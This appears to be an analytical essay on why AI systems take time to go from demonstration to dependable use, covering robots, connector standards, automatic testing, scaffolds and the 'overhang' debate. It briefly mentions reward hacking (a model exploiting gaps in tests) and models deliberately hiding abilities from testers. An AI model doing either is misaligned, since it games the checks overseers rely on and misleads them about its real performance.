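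Remote operation is one way to test these claims. If a person can do a job by controlling the robot from a distance, its hands and cameras are good enough for that job, and the shortfall must be in the model or its training. Ultra's and Weave's staff control robots this way whenever they rescue one. Brooks's objection therefore applies little to packing boxes or folding shirts. It could still be right about jobs that a skilled operator cannot do with today's robot hands, since a better model alone would not make those jobs possible.

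**Movement data** was a missing component and probably still is. Kadam and Parsa describe experiments with π0.5 in which data from other robots and places was important for success in unseen homes. Web data mainly helped with unfamiliar objects and had no statistically significant effect on overall success. Helix 2.5 used no pretrained language or vision model and learned from recordings of people. Figure says it can now collect 35 minutes of such recordings every second. At that rate, it would take less than five hours to match the roughly 10,000 hours of robot data used to train Physical Intelligence's first model, π0. Dyna Robotics (2026) has trained a model on over a million hours of first-person video.

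**Touch** is harder to learn from video. A video of somebody folding a towel shows where the fingers went, but not how hard they pressed. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes robots with touch sensors in their fingertips and cameras in their palms, so some of the hardware now exists. Developers still lack one component, a large collection of touch data, and they would still have to train a model to use it.

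**Safety** also has both kinds of gap. If Brooks is right, safe walking robots need a mechanical part that nobody has built. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) also warns that a model can produce a seemingly sensible action that hurts someone in a crowded home, which safer legs would not prevent.

Poor **reliability** seems to be mostly a problem of unfinished integration, since the same robot with the same model succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. Practice on the job helps. Kadam and Parsa describe RECAP, a method that trains a model on its own attempts and on experts' corrections. On the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the robot's output and roughly halved its failures. They also report that some models with nearly perfect scores on standard tests fail after small changes to the scene, so a high score may be a poor guide to how well a model will work in a new workplace.

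### Is dependable use coming sooner?

Builders now clearly reach a first demonstration sooner. In the four older cases of robots and self-driving cars, the first demonstration came between 19 months and about seven years after builders had the main parts or a design. For SayCan and RT-2, it came between two and seven months after the pretrained model was published. The fairest comparison would also count the time spent collecting robot data, which could bring RT-2's total close to that of the fastest older case.

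It is too early to say whether pretrained models have shortened the lag to dependable use. Unimate took five to nine years to go from a first demonstration to dependable use, and self-driving cars took about 15 years on city streets. RT-2 appeared in July 2023, and by February 2026, 31 months later, Ultra's robots were packing paid orders, though with people on call. Those robots needed so little help that unsupervised work on one narrow job could come soon. But a robot that can do several chores in a stranger's home still fails almost half the time.

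In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics and notes that language models took about five years to get from GPT-3 to Claude Code. The same interval would put dependable general robots in mid-2028, which would equal Unimate's fastest time even though the problem is much harder. However, language models had the advantages of getting most of their training data from the internet and seldom breaking anything when they failed.

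## What shortens the lag, and what does not?

The best-supported way to shorten integration lag is to have a computer check whether each attempt worked. Shared standards for connecting tools, AI that writes the connecting software, and training a model inside its own scaffold probably help too, but the evidence for them is narrower. None of these does much to shorten safety trials, the wait for legal permission, or the time an organisation needs to change how its staff work.

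### Fewer adapters to write

An AI application needs a piece of code called an adapter to use an outside tool, such as a calendar or a database. Without a shared standard, every pairing needs its own adapter, so N applications and M tools need up to N × M adapters. A shared standard reduces the total to N + M, because each application and each tool needs only one adapter, which connects it to the standard.

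| Applications | Tools | Adapters without a standard | Adapters with a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 45 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,010 |

If an adapter takes three days to write, connecting 5 applications to 40 tools takes 600 days of work without a standard and 135 with one. With the standard, a sixth application would need one new adapter instead of 40.

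A standard saves little work until many people use it. On a small project, a builder who connects one application to ten tools and writes both sides of each connection does slightly more work with a standard than without one. If the tools' owners have already written their side, the builder writes one adapter instead of ten.

Anthropic released a standard of this kind, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. The owner of a tool writes a "server" that offers the tool's data in a fixed format, and any application with an MCP "client" can connect to it. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* said that until then every new data source had needed its own custom connection. Weights & Biases' *The Model Context Protocol (MCP) by Anthropic* calls this a "cumbersome M×N problem". Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares MCP to USB-C, which replaced several different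 charging cables.

On 9 December 2025, the project's own announcement, *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation*, reported 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. Anthropic's Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Cursor all supported the protocol. Anthropic gave it to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block, according to the foundation's news page. Rival AI companies had agreed on a connector in about a year, while industrial robots still use well over a dozen protocols.

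MCP's popularity is weak evidence that it helped developers build working systems sooner. Automated build systems download the same development kit repeatedly, so 97 million downloads could come from far fewer developers. MCP also grew during a boom in language-model development. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* reports that the number of public code repositories using a language-model development kit rose 178% in a year, to more than 1.1 million. First versions were also already quick to build without MCP. For example, Auto-GPT took 16 days in 2023.

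The arithmetic is a good reason to expect MCP to save some time, but only on connections. Like ROS in robotics, MCP standardises how programs exchange messages but cannot ensure that the messages are correct. People still have to decide which of their files an agent may read.

### Work that a computer can check

A builder who can test attempts automatically can make far more of them. If an agent solves a problem 10% of the time, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 44 independent attempts (1 − 0.9⁴⁴). Checking all 44 takes 22 minutes with a 30-second automatic test, but more than a working week if an expert has to spend an hour on each.

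The test has to be accurate as well as quick. Suppose it passes every correct answer but also 2% of wrong ones. If the agent solves a problem 10% of the time, about 15% of the answers that pass will be wrong. On a harder problem, which it solves only 1% of the time, about two thirds will be wrong. Reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit gaps in the test instead of doing the job, lets even more wrong answers pass.

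Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect test. After an AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, kruer (2026) argued in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that such problems are the best possible case for agents. The theorem defines success exactly, and mathematicians have examined it for decades. A program called Lean can check the proof, and its designers took great care to prevent it from accepting false ones.

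Most jobs come with no such statement, and writing one can take more work than doing the job. By kruer's anecdotal account, a typical processor design project has about three engineers writing specifications and checking the design for every one who designs the chip. More generally, builders often find out what they want only while building, so they have to keep rewriting the test.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

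Comparing these fields doesn't isolate the effect of testing, because code and mathematics are also entirely digital, their mistakes are easy to undo, and the internet is full of examples to learn from. Coding can also remain hard when tests exist. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that on the company's own work, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), even though engineers can test whether inference code gives the right output and how fast it runs. Some of these trials are also expensive, as some researchers' agents used up to $23,000 of computing a day.

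Experiments that keep the model fixed and let an automatic test choose the scaffold give better evidence of cause.

### AI that writes the connecting software

In these experiments, a program changes the scaffold's code, runs the agent on a set of tasks, and uses the scores to choose the next change. Zhang and colleagues cite two examples, both tested on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. One, AHE, produced the 7-point gain for GPT-5.4 described earlier, and its improvements also carried over to other model families. The other, Meta-Harness, scored 76.4%.

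AHE didn't change the model, so its gain must have come from the scaffold, apart from any luck in the runs. This is fairly direct evidence that cheap, automatic trials can improve an integrated system, but it doesn't show that the search was faster or better than an engineer would have been. Zhang and colleagues also list a gain of almost 14 points from more ordinary changes to a scaffold's instructions, software and checks, although that scaffold started from a much lower score.

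AI can write whole products too, such as the program of about a million lines that agents wrote for a team at OpenAI. But reports of very fast or cheap projects deserve some caution. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) questioned one such claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* and called for independent evaluation. A price like that means little unless we know how much existing code the agents reused and how long people spent instructing them and checking the result.

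Software released faster may also be no better. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the developers of five open-source coding scaffolds released between 1.5 and 18 new versions a week, while two ordinary programming tools averaged 0.6 and 0.8. According to Vaughan's *Don't Blame the LLM*, the study counted 518 releases of OpenAI's Codex in 293 days.

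The researchers then ran each of 35 successive releases of one scaffold, Qwen Code, on 50 software faults with the same model. The share of faults fixed varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant upward trend, while the number of tokens used nearly doubled.

Part of that variation is probably luck, since 16 percentage points is only eight faults. Many releases also change things that this test does not measure, such as the display or the handling of permissions. Releases with many new features tended to fix more faults, though that is only a correlation. Release counts also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of large teams in fierce competition.

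Every decline the researchers documented had passed the project's automatic checks, which tested whether the scaffold's own code worked, not whether the agent still did its job well. Running the agent on dozens of real tasks before each release would have caught more problems, but it costs much more.

### Training a model inside its scaffold

WebGPT took 18 months partly because OpenAI had to train GPT-3 to use the commands for its browser. Developers now do more of this training before they release a model, which Guo and colleagues call "internalization". They train the model in interactive environments to plan, use tools and recover from errors, so the scaffold has less to do. If they train it in their own scaffold, the model should work well with that scaffold as soon as it is released.

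*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence for this. Its 32 scenarios, such as building a board game in stages, take an average of about 90 tool calls each. The researchers compared six models in three scaffolds on ten of the scenarios. Each score is the average percentage of requirements that a model met.

| Model | The benchmark's own scaffold | Anthropic's scaffold | OpenAI's scaffold |
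|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 percentage points in its maker's scaffold. The other five models gained an average of only 1.8 points in it, so a generally better scaffold can't explain the whole gain. GPT-5.2 also did best in its own company's scaffold, but it scored just 1.3 points higher there than in the benchmark's. The other five models lost an average of 3.3 points in GPT-5.2's scaffold.

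There were only ten scenarios, so Opus's average would have risen by 20 points if it had gone from complete failure to complete success on two of them. An older Claude model judged the written work and played the user who gives feedback, which might have favoured Claude's way of working, although the AI judges agreed closely with human experts on a sample of 50 tasks.

It is also unclear whether training caused the gain. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax M2 improved by 10.6 and 8.6 points in Anthropic's scaffold, although other companies made them. Li and colleagues suggest that those companies may have trained the models to suit the scaffold, or that the scaffold's carefully structured instructions may help models of this kind. We cannot determine which explanation is right from the scores of finished models.

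*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) provides a cleaner test by comparing one model before and after training in a scaffold called SWE-agent. The task was to write a missing piece of a program. In the scaffold, with a limit of ten steps, the trained version beat the original. Without the scaffold, the trained version did not beat the original, and both versions did better than they had in it. The trained version needed a limit of 75 steps in the scaffold to match how either version performed without it.

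The training did cause a gain there, but only within one scaffold. A company that controls both the model and the scaffold can therefore benefit more than an outside builder, whose software may not suit the habits the model has learned. Some of the apparent saving also arises because we measure the lag from the model's release, and training in a scaffold moves part of the integration work to before then.

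### Where faster programming saves little

Suppose a hospital wants a system that reads patients' records and warns doctors about urgent cases. AI tools greatly speed up the programming and the tests on old records, but not the other stages.

| Stage | Weeks without AI tools | Weeks with AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Write the connecting software | 10 | 1 |
| Test it on old records | 5 | 1 |
| Get permission to use patients' data | 12 | 12 |
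| Try it on the wards alongside doctors | 26 | 26 |
| Train staff and change their procedures | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 65 | 52 |

The programming is ten times faster, but the whole project is only 20% shorter. Even if writing the software and testing it on old records took no time, the other stages would still take 50 weeks.

**Safety trials** are hard to skip because a system can do well on old records and badly on new patients. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, quotes an example from an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms.

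Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor consider safety a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave. But when the input is a short list of facts about a person, simple statistics may also predict about as well as a large network. In those cases, the delay may do little harm.

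**Permission and liability** can hold back a system that already works. An agent may be able to send a company's emails, but it needs permission to do so, and someone has to answer for its mistakes. If the company is liable, it has good reason to keep a person checking the agent's work, which delays dependable use. Regulators can also withdraw permission, as California did in November 2026 with Waymo's freeway driving. Kapoor and colleagues think some of these limits are harmful, such as bans on legal advice from AI.

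**Missing data and physical trials** often occur together, because a robot or car gets much of its data by operating in the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself board games by playing against itself. Both improved by trying, collecting data and trying again. AlphaZero took a few hours, but the cars took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round of driving.

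The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replies that a human teenager can learn to drive in a few months, and it sees no reason why future AI could not learn from as little data as people do. This is a good argument about learning, but it doesn't help much with proving that a system is safe. A car that learned to drive in a week would still need to drive roughly 300 million miles without a death to show that it was about as safe as human drivers.

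Reform or better simulation could shorten some of these stages. Kapoor and colleagues say pointing out a bottleneck such as clinical trials should be the start of the analysis. They want to know what prevents companies from testing more drugs by computer and how regulators could change their procedures.

### Do organisations set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of AI's effects on society to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast the technology improves. Narayanan's lecture slides list the limits as the final steps from model to product, reliability, safety, organisational change, and laws and norms. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the largest economic and social effects would take decades.

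Much of this case is about how fast finished products spread, which integration lag doesn't include. The case is still relevant to the lag when a system becomes dependable only after people change how they work with it. The hospital's warnings, for instance, are no use until the staff know which ones to act on.

The AI Futures Project answers that AI resembles a human assistant closely enough to fit into existing work without a special project, so a lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also argues that the boldest users will determine the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious ones.

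Agents that can operate ordinary software strengthen this reply. An agent that reads a screen and uses a mouse needs no adapters for the 40 tools in the earlier example, and nobody has to redesign those tools. This could save a lot of time in offices full of old programs, but it is still unclear when people could leave such agents to work unsupervised.

The surveys of doctors and lawyers also measure the use of something less than an integrated system. A doctor who types a treatment plan into ChatGPT chooses the facts, reads the answer and decides what to do, which are steps the scaffold would handle in an integrated system. People can start using AI this way at once because nobody has to automate those steps, so the surveys provide little evidence of how long automating them would take.

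At AI companies, what agents can do seems to be a tighter limit than how fast the organisation can change. The AI Futures Project points out that these companies face little regulation and have staff who are skilled at using AI, so agents should already be doing most of the research there if slow organisations were the main obstacle. But OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, also concludes from early evidence that it cannot. A hospital that wants to use the same agents is limited both by what they can do and by how fast it can change.

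## Can a released model suddenly become much more capable?

New software has given released models abilities they lacked before, and some AI products have gained millions of users within weeks. But there is no good evidence that an unchanged model has ever suddenly become much better at most tasks. The argument that one could has three premises:

1. Released models have a lot of ability that nobody has yet drawn out.
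2. Somebody could draw it out quickly.
3. The gain would be large compared with what the next model will bring anyway.

The third premise is the weakest for programming, where new models have improved very fast. For messier work, such as running a business, all three are harder to dismiss.

### From unspent money to unused ability

Jones (2020), in *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, defined an overhang as a period in which people can already build transformative AI but have not, because nobody has realised it is possible. When somebody does realise it, the resulting system is far more capable than everyone expected. Jones was writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, and his argument was about spending on larger models rather than building scaffolds. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion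 a year on research and another $20 billion on capital projects. Any of them could have paid for a model 100 times larger, and Jones expected such projects within months.

Nine months later, nobody had announced a project that used close to 100 times GPT-3's compute, and Jones admitted that the people with the budgets were much harder to convince than he had thought. A reply to *Are we in an AI overhang?* had already suggested why: Google's two AI laboratories did not believe that making models larger would keep working. Jones may have been right about the size of the overhang, but he expected someone to use it sooner than anyone did.

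In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied a similar idea to existing models. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, compares a language model to a person who has to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Even a very able person would do badly this way. Aschenbrenner called removing this kind of handicap "unhobbling". His examples included step-by-step reasoning, tools, scaffolds, longer inputs and training on human ratings.

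He thought three handicaps still kept GPT-4 from working like a colleague. It had no information about the company using it, could not reason about a problem for long, and could not use a computer. He thought removing these handicaps would probably take a better base model than GPT-4, but "possibly not even that much better".

Aschenbrenner made a rough estimate of how much a model would gain from thinking for longer. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Several months of thought would take millions of tokens, or about 10,000 times as many. In 2021 Jones had found that a program playing the board game Hex could make up for having a tenth of the training compute by using about 16 times more compute while it played. Nobody knew whether language models would follow the same rule, but if they did, 10,000 times more thinking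 would be equivalent to roughly 1,000 times more training, which Aschenbrenner compared to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

By 2025 the argument had become a criticism of how AI companies work. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, by a researcher at the AI company Conjecture, points out that most of what GPT-3 could do was unknown when it came out. It argues that companies put far more effort into building the next model than into studying the last one, so people move on from each model before anyone has found its limits. The researcher expects people to underestimate this unused ability because they tend to treat what they haven't measured as if it did not exist.

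### How much ability is unused?

Aschenbrenner's best evidence came from METR, which had tested GPT-4 on a set of agent tasks. The base model completed 5% of them, and the version that OpenAI released in March 2023, after further training, completed 20%. By mid-2024, more training, better tools and better scaffolds had raised the figure to nearly 40%.

That is an eightfold improvement from one base model, so GPT-4 had ability that its first training had not made usable. But OpenAI made the first part of the gain before the release. The second part took about 15 months, and some of it came from OpenAI training the model further, so a customer with the March 2023 version could not have got all of it by writing better software.

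Situational Awareness reports that GPT-4 alone fixed about 2% of the software bugs in SWE-bench, while Devin, an early coding agent, fixed between 14% and 23%. Much of that difference probably comes from giving GPT-4 its first tools, a gain that can happen only once.

Some people who replied to the 2025 post thought companies had since unlocked much of the capability that was easy to unlock. Developers now use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This should draw out most of what a model can do on the kinds of task it practises.

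One commenter suggested using a model's scores on tasks its developer trained it for to estimate how much it could still improve on other tasks. Suppose a model scores 80% on programming tasks it was trained for, and 30% on office tasks that would be about as hard for a person. A cautious tester could assume that better methods would raise the office score to 80% too. The estimate is crude because nobody knows exactly which office tasks and programming tasks are equally hard. It also assumes that the model has no special talent for office work.

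Business tasks are a plausible place to find a gap like this. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, and it did rather badly. Anthropic thought more careful prompts and easier business tools could fix many of the failures. A commenter guessed that people had put at least ten times as many hours into Claude Code's scaffold as into the scaffolds for such experiments. Others replied that models might be worse at this work than at programming, in which case more hours would help less. Nobody in the discussion had a measurement that could settle the question.

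A more recent experiment shows unused ability on an unfamiliar kind of programming task. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used ProgramBench, in which an agent can run an existing program but has to write its own version from scratch. In a simple scaffold, one agent ran the original program 133 times, and its copy passed 25% of the tests. In a fuller scaffold, the agent ran the original only 43 times, and its copy passed 68%. On another task, the agent in the simple scaffold ran the original too few times, only three before it started writing. The fuller scaffold increased this to 45 and raised the result from 62% to 75%. These are two of the more striking cases out of 200, and the average gain was 6 to 7 points.

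The gap could also grow, because testers' methods may work less well on more advanced models. A commenter on the 2025 post expected this to happen gradually. People usually worry that a model will deliberately hide what it can do, but testers could also miss abilities for more ordinary reasons. This is a reason to doubt the first premise's critics, though the commenter offered it as a new idea, not a finding.

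### Who could draw it out, and how quickly?

Anyone with access to a model can change its scaffold, and the first version of a new combination has usually taken days or months. The larger improvements have mostly needed training. Only the developer can train a closed model, apart from any limited customisation it offers customers, but anyone with enough money and skill can train a model whose weights are public.

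Reasoning models are the best example of an ability that existing models could gain through further training. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, three months after Aschenbrenner described long thinking as an overhang. Schiestle and Imbrie report that Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, suggested a company could get the same improvement on a question by raising the cost of answering it from $0.01 to $0.15 as by raising the cost of training from $1 billion to $10 billion. On those figures, longer thinking is cheaper until users have asked about 64 billion questions ($9 billion ÷ $0.14).

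Aschenbrenner was therefore right that large improvements were available. But people got them by switching to a new model, not through a sudden improvement in GPT-4, which was 18 months old by then.

Once OpenAI had shown that the method worked, others quickly copied it. The Chinese company DeepSeek announced its R1 model in November 2024, and Alibaba released a reasoning model that anyone could download a week later. It took 18 months from GPT-4 for the first company to use this overhang, and about two more for its rivals to follow. A forecaster who hears that a new method works should expect it to spread quickly, but this is little help in predicting when somebody will find the next one.

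Drawing out a model's remaining ability may also take more compute than it used to. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed in 2023 needed less than 1% of the original training compute. But one commenter on the 2025 post said xAI had spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the original training. If that is typical, drawing out the remaining ability could be nearly as big a project as training a new model.

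Critics of the post asked for an example of a useful task that current models fail but could do with a general-purpose scaffold. The author replied with a list of methods rather than an example, and argued that people will know much more about using models in three years, just as they have learned much in the last three. That is a fair point, since few people in 2020 could have described the scaffolds of 2025. But the critics also noted that a good prompt for one task often contains a lot of a person's own knowledge. If an expert spends a week writing instructions for a model, some of the resulting ability comes from the expert, who will need another week to write instructions for the next task.

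### What is a better scaffold worth in months?

The most practical objection to the overhang argument came from a commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, who doubted that giving an existing model the best scaffold of the next three years would help more than waiting six months for a better model. METR had worked hard to improve its scaffolds, but the commenter thought the results were poor compared with what AI companies had achieved in six months of further training.

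Time horizons allow a rough version of this comparison. If horizons double every D months, and a scaffold multiplies a model's horizon by k, the scaffold is worth

months = D × log₂(k)

Kinniment and colleagues put D at about 3.6 months in November 2026, while the older trend was about seven.

| Scaffold multiplies the horizon by | Worth, at a 3.6-month doubling time | Worth, at a 7-month doubling time |
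|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 2 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| 5 | 8.4 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 23 months |

If the chance of failure is constant throughout a task, a scaffold that repairs half of a model's failures doubles the model's time horizon, which is equivalent to 3.6 months of progress. A scaffold that repairs 80% of them is equivalent to 8.4 months.

A scaffold now has to multiply a model's time horizon by more than 3.2 to do better than waiting six months for better models. At the older rate of progress, a factor of 1.8 would have been enough. No commercial scaffold has come close on METR's tasks, where Claude Code and Codex gave no significant gain over simple scaffolds.

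A slow improvement in scaffolds would look even smaller. Suppose better software multiplies an old model's horizon by eight over two years, which would be a very large overhang. If the horizons of new models double every 3.6 months, they would by then be about 100 times longer than the old model's was at the start (2^(24/3.6)), so few people would notice the old model's gain.

Using much more computing power per task can also get more from a released model. A commenter guessed that this would give it the abilities of models 6 to 12 months away, but at a much higher cost. A company would rarely pay that much when it could wait, but a government or criminal group with one urgent task might.

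Older estimates of the value of enhancements are higher. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate that enhancements typically improved a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, he assumed that training compute and better algorithms each added half an order of magnitude (about threefold) per year. Combined, that is a tenfold gain per year, so a gain of 5 to 30 times would equal about 8 to 18 months of progress. But these estimates come from tests that suited the enhancements, and current models already include several of those enhancements.

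One commenter proposed asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's models if given the best possible set-up. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard allows a small test of this. In a simple scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved 52.8% of the tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet, from May 2025, solved 64.9%. In a fuller scaffold, OpenHands, the older model solved 66.4%. On this test, the fuller scaffold therefore raised the older model's score about as much as three months of model progress did.

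However, developers can combine a better scaffold with a better model. Methods that help today's model may also help the next one, as noted in the 2025 post. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 72.4% in its best scaffold, which is higher than the older model scored in any scaffold on the list. Comparing a scaffold's gain with the gain from waiting for a newer model shows how big it is, but the scaffold's gain is still real. If governments or companies stopped releasing new models, better scaffolds would be one of the few remaining ways to make AI systems more capable.

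### Doubts about the conversion

The trend may already include some scaffold gains. METR runs every model in a scaffold, and developers increasingly train their models to work well in one. If scaffolds accounted for a quarter of the growth, models alone would double their horizons every 4.8 months rather than 3.6. A scaffold that doubled the horizon would then equal 4.8 months of model progress. A forecaster who adds expected scaffold gains to the 3.6-month trend may count the same improvement twice.

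The measured doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it in several ways that allowed for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and it always changed by less than 10%. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This uncertainty has little effect on the conversion into months, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged. An error that grows with the length of the task would change it, and ErnestScribbler could not rule that out without more data from METR.

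AI performance on real jobs may follow a different trend from performance on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of time horizons, the length of tasks a model can complete, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted.

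If models improve slowly at a kind of work, a scaffold that doubles their time horizon on it equals more months of model progress. People have also spent the least time building scaffolds for this kind of work. So the case for a large overhang is stronger for ordinary office work than for METR's tasks, even though the evidence is worse.

### Do better models gain less from scaffolds?

The answer is mostly yes for repairs to existing software. Hu and colleagues compared entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that used the same model in different scaffolds, with the simple mini-SWE-agent as the baseline.

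| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Gain with SWE-agent | 9.6 points | 4.1 points | No entry |
| Gain with OpenHands | 13.6 points | 5.5 points | No entry |
| Gain with an entry called "Tools" | 10.4 points | 7.5 points | 5.6 points |

The gap between the best and worst of these four scaffolds fell from 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 7.5 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Guo and colleagues report that with the later Claude Opus 4.5, a simple scaffold and an elaborate one scored less than a point apart.

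Part of the decline occurs because a model that already solves more tasks has fewer left to gain. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining failures that a scaffold removes. For OpenHands, this share fell from 29% to 16%, so the benefit did shrink. For the Tools entry, it hardly changed between the two Sonnet models (22% and 21%) and was 17% for Claude 4 Opus. Different teams submitted these leaderboard entries using their own settings, so the entries are weaker evidence than an experiment.

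Hu and colleagues then ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of software faults. With Qwen, the advantage of the more complex OpenCode scaffold over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 percentage points (18 tasks) for the weakest model to 2.7 (8 tasks) for the strongest, though this drop could be partly luck. With DeepSeek, OpenCode did little for the weakest model, helped the middle ones more, and made almost no difference to the strongest, which scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. A model may need to reach a certain level before it can use a complicated scaffold, and may no longer need one once it improves further.

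Harder, less familiar tasks gave the opposite result. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. The same was roughly true of GitTaskBench, where an agent has to work out how to use an existing codebase for a practical job. On all 200 ProgramBench tasks, Claude Code's scaffold raised the strongest Qwen model's score from 42.9% to 52.3%, and the strongest DeepSeek model's from 45.1% to 52.8%. In Starace's test on GAIA, Claude Opus also gained more from a planning scaffold than smaller Claude models did.

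Two features of the experiment may have made scaffolds look more useful. Hu and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, as Starace did, and a planning scaffold may partly restore it. They also cut the limit on ProgramBench from 1,000 steps to 300. A model in the simple scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, could have run out of steps sooner because it can usually use only one tool per step, while OpenCode allows several.

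Hu and colleagues suggest that developers have trained their models heavily on fixing software bugs, because so many companies report scores on bug-fixing tests. If so, scaffold gains shrink on tasks that developers train for, not simply because models become more intelligent. The gains may stay large, or even grow, on new tasks. This fits the 2025 commenters' view that reinforcement learning has used up the overhang in some fields and left it in others.

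### How scaffold methods become part of the model

Developers often take a method that works in a scaffold and build it into the next model. Schiestle and Imbrie call this system-to-model innovation, and their clearest example is a program for the board game Go.

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had two separate networks. One suggested promising moves, the other estimated who was winning, and a search program combined them to look ahead. In late 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, in which one network did both jobs. It beat AlphaGo 100 games to 0. It overtook the earlier versions after 72 hours of training and used four of Google's AI chips, whereas AlphaGo had trained for several months and used 48.

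The 100–0 result does not show how much merging the networks helped on its own, because the training also changed. AlphaGo had started by studying human games, while AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing itself. DeepMind also kept the search program, which remained outside the merged network.

Step-by-step reasoning took longer to make the same transition. GPT-3's users first elicited it with a special prompt more than four years before OpenAI trained it into o1, and the paper that made it famous appeared 32 months before o1. AlphaGo's networks made the transition in about a year and a half.

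A third case has had less effect so far. Many systems look up documents before they answer, with one model to find the documents and another to write the answer. Researchers at Ant Group built OneGen, a single model that does both, and it did about as well as rival systems on several tests. By July 2025, Schiestle and Imbrie had seen no evidence that it was widely used.

A scaffold that improves today's model may help the next one much less, because the developer has already trained the method into it. Users then get the improvement when the new model is released, along with its other changes, which makes a sudden improvement in an old model less likely to stand out. A good scaffold can still show early what later models will do without it, as step-by-step prompting did.

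Scaffolds may still have more to add. Guo and colleagues expect developers to keep changing what the model learns to do and what the surrounding software does, without removing the software altogether. However well trained a model is, it can't open a file unless the scaffold gives it access.

### What has happened so far

People might say that a model has suddenly become more capable if it gets better at most things, if it gains an ability in one field, or if many more people start using it.

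| Sudden change | Has it happened to a released model? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Better at most tasks | No good example | None |
| New ability in one field | Yes | GPT-4 connected to laboratory equipment, April 2023 |
| Much wider use | Yes | ChatGPT, late 2022, though OpenAI had also retrained the model |

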